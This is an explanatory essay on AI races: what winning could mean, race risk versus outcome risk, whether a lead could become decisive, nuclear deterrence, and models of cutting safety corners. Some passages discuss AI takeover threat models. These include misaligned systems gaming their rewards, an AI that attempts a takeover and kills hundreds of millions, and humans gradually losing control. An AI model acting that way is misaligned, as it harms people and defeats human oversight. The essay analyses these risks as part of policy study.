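# Who wins an AI race, and whether it changes the danger

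## What is an AI race, and what would it mean to win one?

An AI race is a competition in which rivals speed up AI development to reach some level of capability first. The rivals may be companies, states, or companies working with states. Such a race can do harm in two ways. Rushing may cause damage no matter who wins, and even if nobody does. A particular winner may also cause damage afterwards by how it uses its victory. People who argue about whether to race often consider only one of these harms.

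*Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, counts two AI arms races, one among a small number of companies and the other between the United States and China. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. A race between governments could unsettle world politics and make a war between great powers more likely, according to the entry *AI race* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A race between companies mostly lacks this hazard.

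States and companies also compete as teams. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, describes how the states and firms that control AI infrastructure use policy to keep their advantage and shut out competitors. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing down geopolitical rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite both as signs that Americans increasingly believe a race is under way. States and companies on the same team do not always act together, though. The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips, and under certain conditions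 it lets the chip designer Nvidia ship its H200 to China. Rendall and colleagues infer that the government itself has not raced consistently.

Whether racing makes sense for the racers is a separate question. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace distinguishes many people building AI very fast from a game in which going fastest is each player's best selfish move. Only such a game could excuse a developer who imposes large risks on other people because it "has to" win, or who gives up on persuading rivals to slow down.

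The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems became good at improving AI systems, since each generation would then help build the next. Such very fast progress is called an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

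Three more terms describe how things could go wrong. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It can arise without malice, because developers train a system by rewarding results that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find ways to get the reward without doing what the developers wanted. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. Misuse is harm that people cause using AI that does what they ask.

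### What winning can mean

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would become the ruler of the world. The Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* quotes him and urges Britain to help keep the West ahead. Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Neither man said exactly what the winner would have won, and there are at least three possible answers.

A competitor can win by being first to a capability. OpenAI did so publicly in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, which spends extra computation on a problem before it answers. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). It is less clear when someone has won a race to AGI, since a few scholars maintain that AI has already reached it while many others expect that to happen within a decade. Superintelligence lacks a clear finish line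 too. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rejects the idea of a single threshold that makes a country supreme if it gets there a week before its rival. The measure that counts is the lead, meaning how far ahead the front runner is, in months or in measured capability.

Winning can also mean leading in markets and adoption. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", tends toward this meaning when it says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Inventing a technology first does not guarantee this kind of success. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017; OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson doubt that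 any company's market lead will last. They find that AI has few of the network effects that protect early leaders in social media, where a service becomes more useful as more people join. AI customers instead switch between models based on cost and convenience. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides.

The most ambitious meaning of winning is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that the state or company controlling the AI systems could use them to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. Being first is not enough to secure this advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of nuclear weapons. The United States got them first and was dominant for long enough to finish the Second World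 War, but its enemies had the bomb soon afterwards. Whether AI could give anyone a more lasting dominance is disputed.

The United States could win an AI race in one sense while China wins it in another. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, thinks the Americans are running sprints and the Chinese a marathon. Chinese models are catching up but still trail in capability, so the United States is winning if the winner is whoever gets to superintelligence first. But Beijing has written a formal framework of rules for AI at home and offers it as a model to trading partners that adopt Chinese systems. The United States could build superintelligence first and still find much of the world running on Chinese AI under rules China designed. Or China might win most of the world's customers, then lose everything to a rival with a decisive advantage.

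Rapley is a columnist interpreting events, and his contrast does not measure market share, but there is a plausible mechanism behind it. Arbel and Tokson observe that users care about cost, speed and reliability as well as intelligence, and Chinese laboratories have an opportunity here because they have had to learn to do more with less computing power.

### Race risk and outcome risk

Race risk is danger that comes from competing, whoever wins and even if nobody does. Outcome risk is danger that depends on who wins, or on whether there is a single winner at all. (If several groups end up with comparable advanced AI and none dominates, the result is a multipolar outcome.)

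A thought experiment helps to tell outcome risk from race risk. A feared AI disaster involves outcome risk if changing the winner, while the rivals hurry just as much, would make it more or less likely. It involves race risk if it would be less likely had the same company or country built the same AI without hurrying and with no rival close behind. Some dangers involve both risks, and these cause most of the trouble.

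The distinction matters because the two kinds of danger call for opposite remedies. Someone worried about race risk will want to slow down or agree on limits with the rival, while someone who trusts one side and fears what the other would do if it won has a reason to speed up. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, openly accepted this tradeoff when he argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. He is right only if the expected harm from a rival's lead exceeds the harm that extra haste would add, and checking that requires estimating the two separately.

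Scholars drew a similar distinction almost a decade ago. In October 2017 the Czech company GoodAI helped to organise a workshop in Tokyo on the pitfalls of an AI race. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of GoodAI, reported two main worries: that developers would neglect safety, and that the benefits of the technology would not be widely shared. Haste causes the neglect, and whoever wins decides how widely the benefits are shared. Two attendees, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, soon afterwards published a finer distinction.

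Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, discuss three kinds of danger in order. The first comes from race rhetoric, which can do harm even if nobody is racing. The second comes from a real race, whether or not anybody wins it, and includes dangers such as cutting corners on safety and governance or a greater chance of conflict. The third comes from a race that somebody wins. Ó hÉigeartaigh kept this order in slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019), where "What if race is won?" is a separate concern from safety and international tension.

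Talk of an AI race belongs with race risk because it may bring a race about. Each government reads the other's investment as hostile and responds in kind, which the other takes as evidence that it was right to worry. Political scientists call this pattern the security dilemma, and Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor can create one. The Bennett School of Public Policy's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) likewise attributes the framing's power less to its accuracy than to its capacity to fulfil itself.

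Eight years later, Rendall and colleagues sorted the dangers by what goes wrong, rather than by how far the race has got, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had done. They name three dangers of a race to AGI or superintelligence: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third, they say, is new.

The two lists only partly overlap. War belongs under Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's second heading, the race itself, because it can break out without anyone winning. Being overtaken belongs under their third, victory, but covers only the danger to the loser. A victory may also be bad for the winner's own citizens, as Rendall and colleagues recognise elsewhere in their paper when they warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Losing control fits neither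 heading neatly. A race makes it more likely, but it is hard to say who has won if the AI ends up in charge. Rendall and colleagues do not list rhetoric among their three dangers, though they plainly take it seriously as a cause. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they fear that American talk could goad it into starting.

### Sorting five dangers

Skipped safety tests are the clearest case of race risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists racing among the factors that make other dangers worse, because developers in a hurry have less room for caution and alignment research and are less likely to notice warning signs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) traces part of the danger to competitive pressure rather than to the technology itself. The tests would still be skipped if a different developer won, but some developers would skip more than others,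 and to that extent it matters who is ahead.

A dictator with obedient AI is at the other extreme. The AI works as intended, and the dictator would be just as dangerous if he had acquired it slowly, so this is almost entirely outcome risk. But the winner that matters may not be a country. If an American monopoly could empower an American dictator, we need to know who inside the United States controls the systems and what checks they face, as well as which country won.

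A war over a rival's lead is a race risk, because it can start before anyone has won and ruin both sides, but it is motivated by beliefs about outcome risk. A government launches a preventive attack, an attack to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, because it expects defeat to be intolerable. Rendall and colleagues add that this fear need not be well founded, since states that wrongly believe a rival could soon disarm them may still be quick to use force in a crisis.

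Misaligned systems are a harder case still. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats an unsafe race as a hazardous social condition, which makes a disaster more likely but is not itself the disaster. That seems right, and it means the danger has three parts. The first is that a lone developer with no rivals might build a misaligned system anyway, which has nothing to do with racing or who wins. The second is race risk, the danger that haste adds. The third is outcome risk, which arises if one developer would take more care than another, so that the danger depends on who gets there first. Writers who disagree about whether misalignment is an argument for or against racing are often disagreeing about how large these parts are.

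Attacks by small groups, such as terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen, can happen without a race or a winner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses such rogue actors separately from threats to the balance of power between states. This danger grows with the number of people who can get hold of capable AI. It counts as an outcome risk in the sense that a single winner who guarded its systems closely might reduce it, while a world of many developers, some of them releasing open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), might increase it. Racing also contributes if competitors release or leak dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared defences.

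### Three positions

Specialists disagree about what creates the most risk. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers both the race itself and the ambiguous period before AGI arrives as candidates. Most of the argument over racing, however, is between three positions.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes close to saying that the outcome depends entirely on who wins. In 2024 he argued that the United States must compete fiercely to stay ahead because superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. He added that a healthy lead would give it time to work on safety.

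Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the race itself as the danger and hold that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. Racing might be warranted against an opponent who was certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think deterrence and cooperation can change what the opponent does.

Arbel and Tokson say an AI race has no finish line. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that Verity Harding, director of the AI and Geopolitics Project at Cambridge, also sees no point after which a nation could be said to have won. On this view, a lead is worth having, as in any other industry, but it is temporary. Arbel and Tokson allow one exception, which is that a country could win for good by permanently disabling its competitor through conquest, destruction or the threat of annihilation. They think policymakers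 who have this in mind should tell the public.

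## Could one company or country win outright?

Arbel and Tokson allowed one way to win an AI race for good, which was to permanently disable the competitor. A country could do that if it had what the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called a decisive strategic advantage. How big a lead that takes depends on what everyone else has. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*. So however capable an AI system is, its owner can win outright only by being far enough ahead of everyone else for long enough to use the lead.

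### From a lead to domination

The argument that AI could let one company or country win outright starts with the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, gives small early examples, including AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and AI that helps write the code for new AI systems. He warns that the loop would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

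The leader must then turn its lead in capability into power over other people. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways this could happen. Superintelligence might yield a wonder weapon that gets past cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. Or it might speed up science and industry so much that economic power shifts to the country that built it.

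Finally, rivals must be unable to copy the technology, sabotage it, or deter its owner with nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks even nuclear deterrence would fail. LawAI, a research institute concerned with law and AI, reports his claim that superintelligent systems could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The first country to do this would soon be the only nuclear power, and could demand tribute from the others or annex their land. LawAI is unsure whether he is right.

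The argument does not require a sudden win. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) gives four ways for AI systems to gain a decisive advantage over humans, and one of them is gradual. In that scenario, AI makes up a growing part of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to develop more of it and to hand over more control. A sudden gain could still follow, since an AI that had slowly become powerful might later discover how to become much more so. The paper is about AIs and people rather than rival countries, but the same reasoning applies to both. A country that gained a little ground every year, and never lost any, could end up dominant without a breakthrough that anyone noticed at the time.

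Doubts about whether anyone could win outright are only partly reassuring, because doing terrible harm takes less capability than domination does. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) defines a "major strategic advantage" as a level of capability sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) mentions a scenario in which an AI acts too early, fails to take over, and kills hundreds of millions of people in the attempt.

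### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one L months behind the other, and capability doubles every T months. The leader's capability is then 2^(L/T) times the follower's. The table gives this ratio for a few leads and doubling times.

| Lead | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
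| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |

A developer with a four-month lead is twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and sixteen times as capable if it doubles every month. So if progress speeds up equally for both developers, the leader's advantage in capability grows even if its lead stays at four months.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than twentyfold a year. At twentyfold, it doubles about every 2.8 months, so a four-month lead would give the leader about 2.7 times as much cognitive labour as its rival. That is a substantial advantage in a market, but it is hard to see how a country could conquer the world with it. The case for an outright win depends on the doubling time becoming much shorter than it has been.

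Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, showed in 1985 how this might happen. Suppose computing speeds double every two years and AI takes over the work of keeping that up. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Suppose also that a rival stays half a year behind. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is twice as fast as the rival. After three and three-quarter years, the leader has completed four doublings and the rival two, so the leader is four times as fast. About three weeks before the end of the fourth year, it is sixteen times as fast.

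Solomonoff's equations give infinite speed at four years, which nobody expects. Ord asks what would have to be true for growth to come anywhere near this pattern. His answer depends on what he calls the generation time, the time one round of AI improving AI takes. Capability can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so infinitely many fit into one unit of time. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so only finitely many fit before any date. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero, capability can't become infinite in finite time, even if each round brings an enormous improvement.

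Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of AI self-improvement can take. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI better, and rewriting it repeatedly without changing the model would soon stop helping. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would still improve capability by a fixed proportion. If so, growth in an intelligence explosion might first accelerate as automation shortened each round, then settle into a fast but steady exponential once rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off as capability neared some ceiling. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said that self-improvement probably won't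 set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible.

The levelling off matters as much to the race as the explosion. If both developers face the same ceiling, the follower reaches it a few months after the leader, and the large gap between them closes. A leader who wants to dominate has to do so before then. Ord adds that explosions might level off at different levels of capability. A system could reach the limits of its type of algorithm, its training data or its starting design long before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, so a leader with a better starting point might stay ahead.

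This can be dangerous even without infinite growth. Ord gives the example of AI research that becomes ten times faster and then stays at that speed. A developer's four-month lead would then equal forty months of progress at the old speed.

#### What the formula leaves out

The table's numbers do not measure military power, or even intelligence, so they can't show whether a rival's submarines are safe from attack. Ord illustrates the difficulty using chess ratings. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo scale. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. A sixteenfold lead on the basic measure is always the same number of Elo points.

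The formula also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, and it leaves out computing power. In several models Ord reviews, the amount of AI labour equals the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A developer with ten times the computing power of a rival and identical software therefore has ten times the AI labour, even though neither has a lead in time.

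### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might become dominant by getting rich. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could do this without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. The piece is openly speculative, and it sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

National economies have recently doubled about every thirty years. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British and both grow at the same percentage rate, it stays eight times as large. Forethought thinks AGI and robots that can do physical work would change this, because a country could turn output into more labour and use that labour to produce more output. Growth would get faster as an economy got bigger, so bigger economies would pull away from smaller ones.

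Forethought uses the equation Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is a country's starting output and k is a constant, to illustrate how a larger economy could pull further ahead of a smaller one. If two blocs do not trade with each other, and one has 60% of world output and the other 40%, the larger starts out 1.5 times as big as the smaller. Its output approaches infinity at a finite date, and the smaller bloc's output takes 1.5 times as long to do the same. When 90% of the time to the first date has passed, the larger bloc is six times as big as the smaller. At 99%, it is 51 times as big and produces 98% of world output.

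Real economies would stop following the curve before then, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. Even if those economists are wrong, the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave everyone else behind.

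Forethought finds it plausible that one company or country could win outright. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. China could also reach more than half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out.

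However, no country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of what it had been. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if economies were doubling every year or faster, it might consider the loss acceptable. It could also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms, or separate from the other economies gradually.

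The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that lagging countries would copy the leader. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States, so competing American companies would sell their AI's services abroad. If a superintelligent system told workers in a German factory how to build better robots, the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks this effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on chips.

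That is a demanding condition, and recent conduct does not suggest that Washington would meet it. The US government lets Nvidia ship H200 chips to China, its main rival, and has not yet shown the discipline to turn down sales for long-run dominance. A small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI might be more single-minded, as Forethought points out.

A winning bloc could also split. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop its regions from splitting off.

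A country could turn a temporary economic lead into a permanent one by claiming resources in space, where nearly all the sun's energy goes. Less than a billionth of it reaches the earth. Suppose one country had 90% of world output when technology approached its limits. Ordinarily the others would catch up, but if the leader had already claimed 90% of the energy and material in the solar system, they would lack the resources to do so.

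#### Could a company do it?

Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but finds the idea "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else and using its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire factories and machines, because thinking alone does not produce most goods.

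The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far more than a company could buy. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of equipment that can build copies of itself, and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the equipment doubles every month, it will be worth $512 trillion by the end of that period. But Forethought itself estimates that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. Forethought later added that the comparison should use the more powerful AI that would exist after an explosion in software, which makes faster doubling more plausible. Whether nine months would be enough therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly machines can build machines, which nobody has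 measured because the technology does not exist.

A company has an advantage over a country in that its parts are more likely to act together. But it is also subject to a government, which has strong reason to step in before a private firm acquires the industrial base of a great power.

### Can the leader keep its lead?

Rivals copy the leader, which weakens the military argument as well as the economic one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level the leader can dominate anyone one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it plausible that a one-level lead is never enough, and that a leader might need, for instance, to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15.

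This is compatible with Sotala's point that domination doesn't require a sudden jump. A leader could gain fifteen levels one at a time, as long as its lead lasted through all of them. The lead would have to be nearly four years if each level took three months, or fifteen weeks if each took a week. Here too, a modest lead could be decisive only if progress were extremely fast.

Rivals have several ways to catch up. They can train their models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Sometimes they only need to learn that an idea works. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it computed. Forethought thinks this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.

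Rivals can also steal a leading developer's technology. A widely used scale grades AI developers' security from 1 to 5, where 5 means that a developer can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally rate at 2 or 3, and that none could reach 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. Perry World House noted in 2025 that hackers had reportedly broken into OpenAI in 2023, that a Chinese national had reportedly stolen trade secrets from Google in 2024, and that Anthropic had only recently claimed to be protected against sophisticated non-state attackers.

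Theft would hurt a leader less in a fast intelligence explosion than it would today. If capability doubles every month and a thief needs two months to put a stolen model to work, the leader's newest model will by then be four times as capable as the stolen one. The thief also needs enough chips to run the model and people who can improve it. Stealing one model would shorten the lead, but the thief would have to steal repeatedly to keep it short.

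#### Diminishing returns

Catching up may also be easier than pulling ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and a co-author that each extra unit of computing power and data brings developers less improvement than the last. If so, the leader needs much more of both to make each advance than a follower needs to match the previous one. Better algorithms might offset this, since an AI that finds more efficient training methods helps to create a successor that finds still more. But the search for algorithms could also have diminishing returns.

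Economists' models give a condition for which effect is stronger. In the version Ord discusses, the efficiency of AI software, A, improves at a rate proportional to C^λ × A^(1+λ−β), where C is computing power. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well research can be split among many researchers working at once, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. With computing power held fixed, growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. If β is greater, growth is slower than exponential and the explosion dies out.

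Ord shows that measuring returns over a limited period cannot establish whether they will be explosive in the long run. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, returns that look explosive now may fall later, and disappointing returns may recover. If the true value is near the borderline, the data will be too rough and noisy to determine which side it is on.

By the same formula, a developer with ten times a rival's computing power and equally good software would improve about three times as fast if λ were 0.5, and ten times as fast if λ were 1. A rival that copies every algorithm can therefore still fall behind for lack of hardware.

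How much hardware matters also depends on the kind of intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Developers can improve software fastest, because the main delay is training a new model. Building chip factories takes longest. An explosion driven by software alone would favour whoever already owned the most chips and give rivals little time to respond. If it also required new factories, rivals would have far longer, and a country good at building factories might overtake one good at research.

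### Factories and nuclear weapons

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in his chapter of the Perry World House collection that even a large lead in AI would have to be turned into physical capabilities before it could win a war. Suppose an AI produced a brilliant design for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small questions about production, and a military would then face thousands more before it could use the drones. The people involved would disagree and keep information to themselves. Intelligence helps with some of this, but Fearon thinks there are hard limits on how well any process can turn scattered knowledge and conflicting preferences into collective action.

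Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has advanced too slowly to mass-produce them in a hurry. History is a weaker guide if AI itself transforms manufacturing, because no earlier technology could do the work of the engineers who deployed it.

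Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. Fearon starts from Thomas Schelling's observation that they were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but cannot safely invade it, and has failed to pressure it into giving up its weapons programme. If such large advantages give so little power over a nuclear state, Fearon sees no reason why a lead in AI should give much more.

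Some theorists worry, however, that AI might remove the nuclear deterrent itself. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how this could happen. AI might find and destroy all of an adversary's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that command them, or greatly improve missile defence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will probably not end deterrence.

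Fearon has an answer for most of these cases. A state worried about hacking can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. One that faces excellent missile defences can smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. A general can choose a plan of attack by tossing coins in private, and no intelligence could predict the result without information about the tosses. A strike that must destroy every weapon at once cannot be rehearsed at full scale against the real enemy, so although an attacker's AI might estimate a 99% chance of success, the attacker would have no good way to check the figure.

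Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He argues that if one can assume AI has any power one likes, nothing can protect against every imaginable threat. The only rational policy would then be to destroy AI work everywhere at once, by force if needed. Racing to get such an AI first would make little sense, because even one's own government could not be trusted with it.

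He makes a strong case that a few months' lead would not let a country conquer a nuclear power, but his argument is weaker in two respects. First, countermeasures also take time. Disconnecting a command system in advance is feasible, but hiding weapons in foreign cities is slow and risky, and the organisational friction that delays the attacker would also delay the defender. This friction favours the defender only if the defender starts early or the attacker needs much more new equipment. Second, deterrence protects a country only from invasion and threats to its most vital interests. It would not stop a rival from outgrowing that country a hundredfold and claiming the solar system, unless the country was willing to start a nuclear war over economic growth. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would lack even protection from invasion.

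### Who has the advantage?

A country has a decisive advantage only if it, or somebody in it, directs the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore object to treating an intelligence explosion as a path to victory. An explosion could open a large enough gap in a short enough time, but its speed would also leave people less time to notice and correct what their systems are doing. The leader might build an AI capable of dominating the world and be dominated by it along with everyone else. People might also lose control without a revolt, by handing over one decision after another to AI until nobody was really in charge.

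An outright win may still be possible, since a leader might solve the problem of control or simply be lucky, but the objection makes it less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader has a 50% chance of getting far enough ahead to dominate and, if it does, a 60% chance of still controlling its AI. Its chance of winning is then 30%, and there is a 20% chance that it gets far enough ahead but no human wins. Anyone who argues for racing by treating the whole 50% as victory is counting the disastrous 20% as a success.

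### Measuring the lead

By the formula, the four-month lag between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 meant a twofold lead in capability if capability was doubling every four months. This is only one comparison, and OpenAI's announcement had helped its competitors. But it fits the judgment in the Perry World House collection that private developers' decisions were already shifting the competitive balance within weeks or months. A lead like this does not suggest imminent domination unless the doubling time is about to become much shorter.

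Computing power is easier to compare from outside, because large data centres are conspicuous and use a lot of electricity. The same collection reports that American companies such as Nvidia, working with partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, produce most of the world's advanced AI chips, though China's share may grow. That gives the American side an advantage that copying algorithms would not remove. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles. Estimates of who has how much computing power are approximate, partly because one country may operate a data centre inside another, and an observer who knows where the chips are still may not know what they are being used for or how efficient the software is.

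Public comparisons of models can also mislead because they record when a company released a system rather than when it had one. Suppose two releases are four months apart, but the leader kept its model private for three months and the follower released its own at once. The real lead was seven months. This raises the ratio from 2 to 3.4 at a four-month doubling time, and from 16 to 128 at a one-month doubling time. If the follower is the one holding a model back, the comparison can overstate the lead instead.

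Some tests also can't distinguish between the most capable systems. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the computer tasks they can complete, rated by how long each would take a person. Ord notes that the tasks go up to only sixteen hours and that METR warns against using the current version of the test beyond that, so two systems past the limit could look equal when one is much better. Longer tasks would not fully solve the problem, because a system with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable at this kind of work but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

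Automated research makes a snapshot even less informative. Two companies' public models might score the same, even though one company needs six months to produce a new generation and the other, because AI does more of its research, needs three. If each generation doubles capability, then after a year the first company will have improved fourfold and the second sixteenfold. No comparison of their models at the start would have revealed that gap. Ord suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times, both for a model's initial training and for its later training on problems with checkable answers. Those figures would show whether a lead was likely to widen, but not whether it would ever become decisive.

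## Why would racing raise the danger whoever wins?

Suppose two AI companies each plan to test a new system for six months before releasing it. One cuts its testing to four months to launch first, and the other follows for fear of losing customers. Neither gains on its rival, and both release systems with less testing than they wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this a collective action problem, in which each company does what makes sense for itself and all of them end up worse off. The problem arises when caution slows a company down and being first is rewarded. Nobody has to be malicious or even unusually careless, and it makes no difference which company launches first.

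### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a simple model, which later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety sets a team back by one unit of progress. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner builds an AI, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

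A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival, rather than the team itself, wins safely. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity in this sense can be high because two states are old rivals or because the technology would greatly damage the loser's security. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate everyone else therefore has high enmity, even towards a country it has no quarrel with.

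In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would gain nothing from taking risks, so all the disasters result from racing. The model leaves out the possibility that a careful developer working alone might still build a misaligned system.

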